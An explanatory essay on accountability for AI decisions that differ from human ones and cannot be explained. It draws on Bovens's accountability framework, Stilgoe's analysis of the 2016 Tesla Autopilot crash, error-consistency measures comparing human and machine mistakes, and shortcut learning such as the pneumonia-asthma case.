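# Accountability for AI decisions that differ from human decisions and cannot be explained

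## What accountability requires and what it means not to know why a system decided

Accountability for AI decisions concerns who must answer for a decision that an AI system made or shaped, to whom, and what happens if the answer is poor. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, police forces to direct patrols, and courts in the United States to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Scholars of public administration, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have written about the subject, often using the same words to mean different things. The hardest cases are those in which the system reached a decision that a competent person would not have reached and nobody, including its makers, can say why.

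A self-employed carpenter applies to a bank for a loan to replace her van. Her accounts show ten years of steady income and she has never missed a payment, so an experienced loan officer would grant the loan, but the bank's system refuses it. This is a divergent decision, meaning one that a competent human would not have made on the same information. The term leaves open who was right, since the officer might have overlooked a warning sign in the file, or the system might have reacted to something irrelevant. When the carpenter asks the branch manager why the loan was refused, the manager does not know.

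### Giving an account

Writers on AI often use the definition of accountability from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens wanted a way to establish whether European Union institutions were accountable. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and judges its account. It must also be possible for the actor to face consequences.

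In the loan case the actor is the bank. Bovens allows an organisation to fill that role, and courts often prefer this because they can then hold the organisation to account without working out which official did what. The forum could be the carpenter herself, an ombudsman, a financial regulator or a court. These forums differ in strength. The carpenter can ask questions and form a judgement, but she can impose little beyond taking her business elsewhere. Bovens speaks of "consequences" rather than sanctions because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress without being able to punish anyone formally, and because a forum may also reward. The consequences need only be possible, but without that possibility the actor is only supplying information. A bank that put all its lending statistics online would be transparent, but it would not be accountable until a particular forum could question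 it about them.

When nobody knows why the system refused the loan, the bank can still hand over the application, the score and the time of the refusal, but it cannot explain or justify the decision. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) applies Bovens's scheme to the algorithms of public bodies and argues that if the actor lacks information about how the input led to the output, it has nothing to explain and the forum has nothing to challenge. The forum is then left with little to judge except the result. A regulator can still fine a bank that cannot explain itself. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi) quotes a view that the power to punish is enough to make someone accountable, even if they provide no information. By Bovens's definition, a fine alone would be only part of accountability.

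Busuioc reserves the role of actor for the people and organisations that build, buy and use the system. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, likewise says that the aim is to let human users explain the decisions they based on a system, and that nobody should expect the system to explain them. The bank can therefore still account for its own choices, such as buying the system and leaving loan decisions to it, even where it cannot account for the refusal.

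A bank can also satisfy one forum and fail another. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) uses the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between agent and forensic accountability. In agent accountability, someone who delegated a task checks how the delegate performed it. In forensic accountability, people look for the source of a wrong and ask what should follow. Lechterman imagines a credit-rating algorithm that widens access to credit, limits arbitrary decisions by loan officers and lowers default rates, but treats certain people unfairly. The bank's board, which delegated the lending, would have every reason to be content with the algorithm, but the carpenter would not.

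Accountability differs from responsibility and liability, though everyday speech often confuses them. Bovens points out that French, German and Dutch have no exact equivalent of the English word "accountability". Responsibility means deserving blame or praise for an outcome. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can exist without blame. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of the intergovernmental body's AI principles, makes similar distinctions, but it also uses "responsibility" for a mere causal link between an actor and an outcome.

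Suppose the carpenter loses a contract because of the refusal. The bank is accountable if a regulator can make it explain the refusal. An engineer who knowingly left a fault in the system is responsible. The bank is liable if the law obliges it to pay for the lost contract, and under strict liability it would have to pay even if nobody was at fault. Philosophers disagree about whether accountability presupposes responsibility. Lechterman reports one view that it does and a contrary view from Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote an early study of accountability for computers. On Nissenbaum's view, a person may have to answer for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine caused. This view suits machine decisions better because a forum can then summon the bank without first finding a culprit. There may be no culprit, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

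### Rules that nobody wrote

An algorithm is a set of rules that a computer carries out in sequence. In older software, a programmer writes the rules, for example "refuse if repayments exceed 40 per cent of income". Anyone who can read the program can point to the line that led to the carpenter being refused.

In machine learning, as *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes it, the computer picks up patterns from data instead of following predefined rules. The bank's engineers collect records of, say, 200,000 past loans and their outcomes. They choose a model, a large formula with many adjustable numbers called weights, and give the weights arbitrary starting values. A training program then puts a past application through the formula, compares the prediction with what the borrower did, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many such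 corrections, the predictions become useful, and the engineers stop adjusting the weights and use the model on new applications.

The engineers wrote the correcting procedure, but nobody wrote the rule it produced, which depends on the training records. Müller makes the familiar point that a program trained on biased data reproduces the bias. If the engineers had trained the model on loan officers' past decisions instead of repayment records, it would have learned the officers' prejudices along with their skill.

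Many of the most powerful models are neural networks, which arrange their weights in layers, each using the results of the one before. Busuioc gives the example of a network that identifies pictures of cats. The first layer responds to edges and simple gradients, and later layers combine these into larger shapes such as faces. When computer scientists visualised the intermediate layers, they found superimposed fragments that a person would not readily recognise as features of anything. A credit network might similarly combine the spacing of deposits, the hour of the application and the age of a phone contract into one quantity that bankers have no word for. That quantity could help predict default even if it meant nothing to the carpenter or the officer.

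A language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word, then trained further to follow instructions and give useful answers. It produces an answer by making these predictions one after another. A bank could give a language model the carpenter's file and ask for a recommendation with reasons. The model would produce the reasons by the same process as the recommendation, so a fluent paragraph about her cash flow would not by itself establish what led to the refusal. An AI agent, today usually built around a language model, can also take actions, such as querying a credit bureau, searching a company register and writing to the applicant. The result of each step shapes the next, so a refusal could result from a register entry that the agent misread many steps earlier.

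### Secrecy, skill and scale

A system is opaque to a person who does not know its grounds for a decision. Müller cites the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who held that a process is opaque to someone at a particular time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that bear on knowledge. The refusal may therefore be opaque to the carpenter but clear to the bank's engineers, or opaque to the engineers too until they investigate.

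In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science and technology policy, also uses her classification. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell separated the three because each needs its own remedy.

Secrecy is the simplest reason for not knowing. The company that sold the bank its scoring system may treat the method as a trade secret, which would hide even a short, readable set of rules from the carpenter. In principle, disclosure solves this completely. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) warns that companies and governments have clear interests in keeping such secrets, which makes disclosure hard to obtain.

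Lack of technical skill is a different obstacle. Even if the company published its code, the carpenter could not read it. Disclosure might still help her if someone who can read the code advised her, so *The Tyranny of Data?* recommends independent experts for affected people, along with better education in computing.

Burrell's third source of opacity is the scale and workings of machine learning itself. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls it "cognitive mismatch" and quotes her contrast between mathematical optimisation in a very large number of dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Disclosure does not help much here, because even a complete printout of a network's weights would not tell a reader why the carpenter was a bad risk. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that there can be too many weights and connections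 even for people competent to understand the machine in principle. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* likewise holds that regulation and education can reduce the first two kinds of opacity, but that the third is inherent in machine learning. The remaining options are to choose a simpler model, which may be less accurate, or to apply one of the methods that researchers have devised for explaining complex ones.

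Even experts can struggle to understand published code. Lechterman recounts that when the discussion site Reddit released code showing how its content moderation algorithm worked, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it.

In practice, the sources of opacity occur together. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* attributes the opacity of language models both to their technical complexity and to the commercial interests around them, and notes that outsiders know little about the training data or how companies monitor the output. This matters to the carpenter because a bank that cannot find out the reason for a decision and a bank that could find out but prefers not to both tell her "the system has decided". Müller calls the second situation shallow opacity. If a forum mistakes the second bank for the first, it will excuse the bank as unable to answer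 when it is refusing to.

### Causes and justifications

Suppose the bank does investigate, and its engineers find that the system approves the carpenter if they change her postcode and nothing else. The bank now has a causal explanation, an account of what in the system and its input produced the decision. The carpenter is no better off, because her address is not a good reason to refuse her. She still lacks a justification, an account of the reasons that make a decision right or acceptable. Müller argues that people often want a justification. Someone who asks "why?" about a rejected credit card application wants reasons as well as causes, and worries that the decision rested on the wrong criteria.

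Conversely, the bank's engineers may be unable to trace anything in the network, but a reviewer rereads the file and finds that the carpenter has guaranteed her brother's debts. The bank's published rules treat this as grounds for refusal, and the officer would have missed it. The refusal was correct under the rules, and the bank can defend it before any forum, but it still does not know whether the guarantee influenced the system's output.

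That ignorance weakens the defence. Bovens requires the actor to justify its conduct, and a reason found afterwards supports the result without showing that it played any part in the decision. If the system refused the carpenter because of the postcode, it will also refuse the carpenter's neighbour, who has guaranteed nothing. A forum that wants to know how the system will treat the neighbour therefore needs the cause as well as a justification. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who lists among the tasks of accountability both establishing facts and causes and applying standards to the conduct and the reasons given for it.

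A loan officer can state her reasons, and a forum can check them against the file and her other decisions, but she cannot trace the causes of her own judgement. Müller thinks human abilities here are "not too impressive", and cites Zerilli and colleagues for the charge that critics hold machines to a double standard. He answers that nobody is asking for full transparency. People ask for some justification, and for more as the stakes rise. The charge does count against anyone who demands a complete causal history of the carpenter's refusal, but it counts much less against a demand for reasons, which the officer can meet.

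Divergence and inexplicability can each occur without the other. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* points out that many decision systems use simpler models than neural networks, such as decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions. If the bank's tree refuses every self-employed applicant with less than twelve years in the trade, its refusal of the carpenter differs from the officer's judgement, but anyone can see which branch produced it. The bank and the regulator can then argue in the ordinary way about whether the twelve-year rule is sensible.

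A neural network, however, may approve the neighbour's loan, as the officer would have, without anyone being able to explain why. Its agreement with the officer is weak evidence that it relied on grounds similar to hers, and a pattern that gives the right answer for him may give the wrong one for the next applicant. But applicants seldom complain about an approval, so no forum asks the bank to explain it, and the bank may not discover that it cannot explain the system's decisions until the system refuses someone like the carpenter.

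## Jack Stilgoe's account of learning from decisions that machines cannot explain

Like the bank, carmakers and regulators discovered only after a system's decision went wrong that they could not explain it. In 2016 a man died in a Tesla that was steering itself. In his 2018 paper *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe uses that death to ask who learns from such failures, what they learn and how. Nearly all his evidence concerns cars. He works at University College London in science and technology studies, a field that examines how societies and technologies shape each other.

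### The crash near Williston

On a clear, dry afternoon in May 2016, a truck crossed a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S. The car did not brake. It hit the trailer at 74 miles per hour, nine above the limit, and passed underneath, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver, Joshua Brown. He had switched on Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and adjusted its speed to the traffic. Tesla made the death public on 30 June in a blog post that described Autopilot as "in a public beta phase", meaning that customers were using a product still being tested.

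Three public bodies investigated and reached different conclusions about fault. The Florida police blamed the truck driver for failing to give way. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that decides whether a carmaker must recall a vehicle, reported in January 2017. It examined Autopilot feature by feature and noted that the emergency braking was designed to prevent rear-end collisions, so it was not expected to handle a truck crossing the car's path. The agency thought Tesla's warnings could have been more specific, but its main recommendation was that drivers read the manual and know the system's limits. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, Stilgoe's 2018 essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, treats this as a finding that Brown was also at fault.

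The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the probable cause of every air accident in the United States and of some road crashes, finished its investigation in September 2017. A Tesla engineer and former crash investigator helped its staff extract the car's records. Autopilot was on for 37 and a half minutes of Brown's 40-minute journey, and his hands were off the wheel for 37. He touched the wheel eight times in response to warnings, and once went six minutes without touching it. The board calculated that he would have had at least ten seconds to react if he had seen the truck. In its statement of probable cause, it criticised a design that let a driver disengage for so long and use Autopilot in ways that Tesla's own guidance ruled out.

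The board's investigators were experts and had the manufacturer's help, but they could not explain why the system had missed the truck. One of the board's staff told a meeting that the data showed that detection "did not occur, but it was not sufficient to let us know why". An attentive driver would have braked, so this was a divergent decision, if a failure to detect something counts as a decision.

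Stilgoe treats that sentence as evidence of what machine learning does to accountability. But the sentence is about the data the board obtained, and a car with any kind of software can fail to record the grounds for a decision. The agencies also knew part of the answer, because NHTSA and Mobileye, the Israeli company that supplied Tesla's vision system, both said that emergency braking at the time did not respond to vehicles crossing from the side. The Williston crash is therefore better evidence that investigators can lack records than that nobody could ever have understood the network. The NTSB also found fault with Tesla's design despite the missing explanation.

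### The computing equivalent of a hunch

Stilgoe defines social learning as how society and its institutions make sense of novelty. This includes people learning from one another and institutions revising their rules as they find out more. A new technology usually arrives before anyone has settled how safe it must be, who pays for harm, or where carelessness becomes recklessness. Accidents help settle these questions by exposing assumptions that nobody examined while everything worked.

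Stilgoe's model is aviation. The NTSB has a saying that "anybody's accident is everybody's accident", and 2017 was the first year of the jet age in which nobody died in a commercial passenger jet crash. He credits the board's investigations with only part of that record. He warns that institutions resist lessons they do not want. He thinks NHTSA missed an opportunity at Williston by concentrating on what the driver should have known, and that it might have framed the case very differently if the car had killed a pedestrian.

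Machine learning makes this kind of learning harder. Engineers first wrote rules of the form "if this, then that", but driving involves more situations than they could write rules for, so they turned to neural networks trained on recordings of driving. Sebastian Thrun, who once led Google's self-driving project, claimed that "the data can make better rules". A network can respond usefully to a scene that no programmer foresaw, but nobody can point to a rule that explains the response. Stilgoe calls such an output "the computing equivalent of a hunch", and says that it puts the "what" ahead of the "why" or the "how". His example is Google's image software, which labelled photographs of black people as gorillas. Google's own engineers could not find the source of the problem.

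Stilgoe calls the separation of outcomes from processes a substantial barrier to social learning. Suppose an experienced nurse senses when a patient is about to deteriorate, and she is usually right. Her colleagues can count her successes, but they cannot adopt her method or tell in advance where it will fail. The comparison with a neural network is limited, because colleagues can ask the nurse what she noticed, and she can learn to put it into words. Engineers can also test a network in a way that is impossible with a nurse, by giving it the same input a thousand times with one detail changed.

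Stilgoe also notes that an explanation that satisfies engineers may not satisfy a sceptical campaign group.

### Products and processes

Regulators had already argued about "what" and "why" in the 1990s, over genetically modified crops. American regulators judged the product, meaning the seed, its traits and its risks. They could accept a new crop as "substantially equivalent" to its conventional predecessors and ask little about how it was made. European regulators examined the process of modification, because a new process might bring uncertainties nobody had thought to test for. The disagreement led to a dispute at the World Trade Organization.

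Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, took the product view of Autopilot. When the editor of Fortune magazine criticised Tesla for not disclosing the Williston crash sooner, Musk told journalists to "do the math". More than a million people die on the roads each year, he said, and about half would have lived if everyone had Autopilot. If he was right, demanding an explanation for each remaining crash could lead to more deaths by delaying the technology. Musk drew this conclusion himself, telling reporters they were killing people if they put anyone off using an autonomous vehicle.

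The arithmetic had little evidence behind it. Gill Pratt of Toyota thought it would take a trillion miles of testing to be reasonably sure of safety, and in 2016 Autopilot was a driver's aid with known gaps. In Issues in Science and Technology, Stilgoe criticizes the framing more than the figure. People who know that flying is safer than driving still expect investigators to find out why an aeroplane crashed. Averages also hide who gains and who loses, and Autopilot was never going to be available to everyone. Self-driving cars could also bring new kinds of disaster, such as software attacks or confusion about whether the person or the machine is in control.

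None of this fully answers someone who would accept all those drawbacks to save half a million lives a year. The essay gives a better, more practical answer, which is that a record of good results covers only the situations in which the system produced them. Regulators need to understand the process to judge how the system will cope with unfamiliar situations. Without that understanding, they may not learn why it fails until it is too late.

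Stilgoe uses "process" to cover both how a network turns an input into an output, which may be opaque to everyone, and how people made the system, including which data they gathered, which task they set and what they assumed about drivers. Carmakers, like the bank, can account for their own choices, so a regulator could scrutinise much of the process even if nobody can yet explain the network's decisions.

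### Codified irresponsibility and private lessons

The 2018 paper discusses cars that have to make life-or-death choices in a crash. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could hand those choices to the machine and make them impossible to account for. Stilgoe calls this danger "codified irresponsibility", the paper's best-known phrase, and warns that companies might find it useful for escaping legal claims and for not having to learn from their failures. He does not claim to have found this happening.

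After Williston, Tesla tried to deflect blame by calling the circumstances exceptional and saying that the driver remained responsible for safe driving. It did not claim that its software was inscrutable. Users are often left with the responsibility when automation fails, and Stilgoe calls their position the "moral crumple zone", a term he borrows from the anthropologist Madeleine Elish. Tesla was therefore trying to shift responsibility in an older way than the one Stilgoe's own phrase describes.

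Tesla did learn from the crash. In the following months it sent new software to every car. Drivers now had to touch the wheel more often, and those who ignored the warnings had to drive themselves for the rest of the trip. The software also relied more on radar, which is better than a camera at picking out a white truck against a white sky. By the time NHTSA reported, the system it was assessing had changed markedly.

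Stilgoe worries that the lessons stayed with the company, a problem he calls the privatisation of learning. Owners of Tesla cars agree to send driving data to the firm, which uses the data to update the whole fleet. Musk said that when one car learns something, "they all learn it". The lessons do not reach other manufacturers' cars or regulators. When the magazine Consumer Reports asked for a moratorium on Autopilot, Tesla replied that it relied on "real-world data, not speculation by media", although the magazine had no access to those data.

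Little information reached the public under California's reporting rules. The state asked companies to report disengagements, which occur when self-driving technology fails and a person has to take over. Tesla claimed that by the end of 2016 its customers had driven more than a billion miles on Autopilot, but its report to the state covered only four test cars, which had driven 550 miles that year and disengaged on average every three miles. The rule applied to prototypes, so it did not cover the far larger experiment that customers were conducting. Companies also largely decided for themselves what counted as a disengagement.

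Rival engineers disagreed about how much opacity a self-driving car needs. After the crash, Tesla stopped working with Mobileye and moved to hardware from the chipmaker Nvidia, which favoured "end-to-end" learning, in which a single network takes in camera images and learns to steer by imitating human drivers. Mobileye's founder argued for several specialised subsystems, such as one to find pedestrians and another to read road signs. Each would combine machine learning with formal rules, which he expected to handle rare events better. Nvidia and Mobileye both had products to sell, but their disagreement supports Stilgoe's view that inscrutability was partly a choice, and that companies had used the claim that opacity was inevitable as an excuse.

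### Numbers, design and purpose

Developers of self-driving cars disagree about whether they need to know why a system acts as it does. Between 2019 and 2021, Stilgoe and his team interviewed 50 developers, researchers and policymakers in Britain, the United States and Europe for 30 to 90 minutes each. He drew two competing accounts of safety from these interviews and from public sources, and published them in 2021.

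He calls one of them safety in numbers. It assumes that a machine that works will cause fewer deaths than human drivers do, so the evidence consists of miles driven without harm. In April 2020 Tesla's head of artificial intelligence announced that the company's cars had covered three billion miles on Autopilot. Google had earlier promised its engineers large bonuses if their cars completed about 100,000 miles on California's roads. One well-known calculation put the requirement at 275 million faultless miles. Several interviewees distrusted the numbers. One said that a hundred miles of straight road between two junctions proved nothing, and another that a hundred million miles in the Nevada desert would be no help in London.

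Engineers who favor safety by design see a prototype car as a heavy robot moving at speed among people, and think its makers must show why it will not kill anyone. They limit the roads and weather in which the car may operate and build in backups for parts that might fail. Many of them also want to understand the software's decisions. One told Stilgoe that somebody in the company has to sign off each system and take personal responsibility for it, and that nobody could sign off a deep neural network whose decisions they could not interpret. The signature identifies a person whom an accountability forum can question about the system.

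Other interviewees saw no need for such grounds. An AI specialist at a start-up pointed out that people take vaccines on statistical evidence without understanding how they work. Another developer compared neural networks to Microsoft Windows, whose millions of lines of code no one can follow, and said regulators should look at the tests instead. The vaccine comparison is reasonable, but it sets a high standard, because regulators require controlled trials before they approve a vaccine, and these provide much stronger evidence than a company's own count of the miles its cars have driven. The Windows comparison is weaker, because most people can restart a computer when it fails, while a self-driving car's failure can kill someone.

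In 2018 and 2019 the UK Department for Transport and Sciencewise, a programme for public dialogue on science, brought together 150 people in five places over three weekends to discuss driverless cars. The participants wanted evidence of safety, and they also asked what the cars were for and who would benefit. One woman worried about sharing a car with strangers late at night, a danger that crash statistics do not measure. Another participant accepted that people would learn from accidents but did not want their own family to be the victims. Most supported the technology on conditions, including clear guidance on accountability and new regulatory bodies.

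Stilgoe concluded that the question "how safe is safe enough?" leads to "safe enough for what?" and "safe enough for whom?" He selected the interviewees and did not count their views, so the study shows the range of opinion among developers but not how common each opinion is. He also helped design and run the public dialogue, whose participants were judging a technology that Britain had barely begun to use.

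Experience since then suggests that better performance is not enough to make people trust a technology. Stilgoe's *What does it mean to trust a technology?* discusses an October 2023 survey in which 37 per cent of Americans said they would be comfortable riding in a self-driving vehicle, down from 41 per cent in 2021, although the vehicles had improved greatly over the decade. People who had used them were more enthusiastic. Experientia's summary of the article lists its lessons from the social sciences: people trust people, not things, and public trust depends partly on whether people think a technology is beneficial and well governed. More trust is also not always better, since Joshua Brown trusted Autopilot too much.

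### Sharing data, testing and asking the public

Stilgoe's first remedy, in his essay in Issues in Science and Technology, is to make companies share data. The NTSB learned what happened in Brown's car because Tesla chose to cooperate, and Stilgoe thinks investigators should not have to depend on goodwill. US regulators had tried for years and failed to require crash recorders in cars. Stilgoe supports a proposal by the roboticist Alan Winfield and the social scientist Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", a recorder for robots that would let people other than the makers learn from accidents. He would also have companies share data on near misses, as NHTSA had suggested in largely voluntary guidance in 2016. Industry representatives replied that the data had commercial value and should stay private except where safety came first.

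The NTSB could not determine why the system missed the truck, and a recorder alone would not have changed that. Investigators already had the car's speed, its warnings and the movements of Brown's hands. They would also have needed a record of how the software processed its camera and radar signals, and someone able to interpret it. Stilgoe concedes that companies must do more than share their data, and that artificial intelligence itself has to become more accountable.

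It also recommends a scheme by David Danks and Alex John London, two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, that resembles the approval of medicines. A public body would test each system before release and monitor it afterwards. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer and would not require anyone to explain individual decisions.

*How Driverless Cars Think*, a reply by two Carnegie Mellon philosophers in *Issues in Science and Technology*, endorsed data sharing and added a difficulty that Stilgoe had mentioned only in passing. Accident-free test miles are useful evidence only if the test roads resemble the roads where people will use the car, and deep networks make that resemblance hard to establish. Two streets that look alike to an engineer may differ in a detail the network responds to. The philosophers would therefore require developers to disclose how they linked their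 tests to real use and how they checked that link. A product regulator thus has a reason to examine process, because without some knowledge of what the network responds to, the regulator cannot tell which roads the mileage figures apply to.

They also pointed out that developers have to choose between values. A car cannot always both drive as safely as possible and obey the law, since keeping to the speed limit may be dangerous when everyone else is speeding. Whoever decides which comes first can explain that choice to a forum, even if nobody can explain what the car did at a particular junction.

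Stilgoe has since extended his case for public involvement to AI in general. *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens’ assemblies can help* describes exercises in which AI companies consulted the public. In one, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans to vote on statements such as "the AI should not be toxic". Such consultation can influence the rules for a system's behaviour, but it does not help someone find out why the system decided against her.

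### From cars to loans, care and benefits

Stilgoe discusses decisions about people only briefly in his essay in Issues in Science and Technology. He cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that found a risk-assessment algorithm was biased against black people. He objects both to the bias and to the inscrutability of the algorithm and its owner, and argues that efficient algorithms are no excuse for failing to explain decisions and hold individuals responsible. Whether the rest of his argument applies to the carpenter's loan depends on how a loan differs from a crash.

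The worry about private learning also applies to lending. The company that sold the bank its scoring system may supply dozens of lenders, and it may be the only one able to notice that the system is rejecting creditworthy self-employed applicants at all of them. If it corrects the model without telling anyone, other vendors learn nothing and the carpenter never hears that her refusal was a mistake. A regulator who investigates a year later may find, as NHTSA did with Autopilot, that the system has already changed.

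Stilgoe's reliance on accidents does not transfer well to lending. A crash is public, and everyone agrees that it should not have happened, but a refused loan leaves only a letter. If the carpenter would have repaid the loan, the bank never finds out, because it did not lend to her. The bank can count defaults among the people it accepted but not the good borrowers it turned away, so safety in numbers is even less informative in lending than on the road. To learn about its mistaken refusals, the bank would have to lend to some of the applicants its system rejects and see who repays, which would cost it money whenever the system was right.

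In medical care, outcomes are easier to see but harder to trace to a machine's decision. A hospital might use a system to rank patients for intensive care and later find that a patient with a low score has died. Very ill people die for many reasons, and the score may have changed how closely staff watched the patient. A single death will rarely show the system's role as clearly as the Williston crash showed the failure to detect a truck. The hospital would need to compare many patients, which requires the shared records that Stilgoe asks for.

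Decisions about benefits raise a different problem, because good results on average do not justify a wrong decision in an individual case. Suppose an agency's system stops disability payments, and officials who reread the files find that it was right in 98 cases out of 100. The other two claimants have lost money they are legally entitled to. Each can demand reasons for the decision in her own case, and a promise to learn from the error and treat later claimants better does not provide them. Joshua Brown's family did take some comfort from that kind of learning, and described the improvements that followed the crash as part of his legacy. A claimant who cannot pay her rent has no reason to do the same. Social learning mainly protects people affected by later decisions, but accountability also requires an answer to the person already harmed.

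Data sharing would also need more care. Loan and benefit files contain intimate details about people's health, debts and families, so a public archive of failures would have to protect the people it described. Letting lenders learn as a fleet carries another risk. The carpenter can now try another bank if one bank's system refuses her for a bad reason, but if all the banks trained their systems on the same shared records, they might all refuse her for that reason.

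## Where machine decisions depart from human ones

If every bank's system might refuse the carpenter for the same bad reason, she needs to know how often different decision-makers make the same mistakes. A system can be as accurate as a person but make mistakes on different cases. Researchers have measured this overlap in people and machines since 2020, mostly using pictures.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

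Suppose a loan officer and a system each judge the same 100 old loan files, and the bank knows which borrowers repaid. Each gets 80 right. If both misjudged the same 20 files, replacing the officer with the system would change no decisions. If the system misjudged 20 other files, 40 applicants would receive a different decision.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency to tell these situations apart. It uses Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's ratings of the same things. The observed agreement is the share of cases on which both deciders were right or both were wrong. The expected agreement is what chance would produce if two deciders of that accuracy made their mistakes independently. For the officer and the system, chance would make both right in 64 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and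 both wrong in 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2), so the expected agreement is 68 per cent. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the observed agreement is 72 per cent, kappa is 0.04 divided by 0.32, or 0.125. A kappa of 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same files, 0 would mean that they shared as many mistakes as expected by chance, and a negative value would mean that they shared fewer.

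In this example, the officer and the system were both right on 66 files and both wrong on six. They gave different answers on the other 28. Each was 80 per cent accurate overall, so each was right on 14 of the 28, which means that half of the system's divergent decisions were correct.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove that when two deciders are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of results one would have to copy from the other, deciding the rest independently, to produce the observed overlap. A kappa of 0.125 means the overlap is what it would be if the system had copied the officer's result on one file in eight.

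Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used results from an experiment in which ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, kappa averaged 0.331 between people, but 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used neural network. It was no higher for CORnet-S, at 0.066, although the designers of that network had modelled it on the visual system of primates. The two networks had a kappa of 0.711 with each other, so they made largely the same mistakes, and these were mostly different from the mistakes people made.

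The researchers concluded that people and networks very probably recognised objects in different ways. Shared mistakes are necessary for a shared method but do not prove one, because two programs can sort a list by different methods and always produce the same result. Even a kappa near 1 would not show that the bank's system weighed the carpenter's accounts the way an officer does.

### What later measurements found

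The networks of 2020 were less accurate than people on those unusual pictures, but the best systems have since caught up. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) distorted photographs in six artificial ways unlikely to occur in training data from the web, such as covering them with stickers or rebuilding them as mosaics of other pictures. They tested 19 people and 58 vision models. The best models matched or beat the best people, but equal accuracy does not show that models and people make the same mistakes.

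In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) took an older collection of distorted pictures and grouped the distortions by how hard people found them. Models that combine vision with language made the most human-like mistakes across the difficulty levels. Some pictures misled people and models into the same wrong answer, but overall people shared more mistakes with one another than with almost any model. The study tested older types of model, so it provides little evidence about the newest systems.

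These figures need careful interpretation. When Klein and colleagues re-examined results for 52 models, the gap between people and machines remained, but many differences between models were too small to distinguish from noise. They recommend at least 1,000 test cases per decider. With only 100 files, the bank could not distinguish a kappa of 0.125 from zero. Kappa also depends on accuracy. If one decider makes no mistakes, kappa is zero however accurate the other is, so a system can score low simply because it outperforms people.

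Language models may be closer to people in some kinds of reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared their answers to everyday reasoning questions with human participants' answers. In 15 of 22 combinations of question type and wording, one fairly small model, gemma-4-12b, matched individual people about as closely as people matched one another. The study considered whether some participants had used a language model to answer, which would inflate the match. Its results are not comparable with the kappas for pictures because it measured correlation, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann rejected as a poor measure of agreement.

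The evidence that language models share mistakes with one another is stronger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and that this was more common between accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both missed.

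*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether a second opinion from another model would help. When models missed a multiple-choice question about Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote did not always select it. Shared mistakes may not explain the whole shortfall, because a vote that gives weak and strong models equal weight can also do worse than the best model. Still, if three banks used language models and all three refused the carpenter, she should not treat the refusals as three independent judgements.

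### Patterns that hold only in the records

Machine decisions often depart from human ones because the machine has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a network can identify cows by the grass and fail when a cow stands on a beach. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes networks that rely on an image's background or texture because these are easier to learn than the object itself. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this one problem. They suggest that animals and students may take shortcuts too. A pupil can pass an exam by memorising past answers without understanding the subject, but teachers usually know to look for this.

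*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known medical example, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the project's systems produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying, which is the opposite of what any doctor would have said.

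The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered their death rate.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one set of patients they scored 0.86 on a measure called AUC, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers could not tell what the networks had learned, but they assumed it included the asthma pattern, because the networks were trained on the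 same kind of records.

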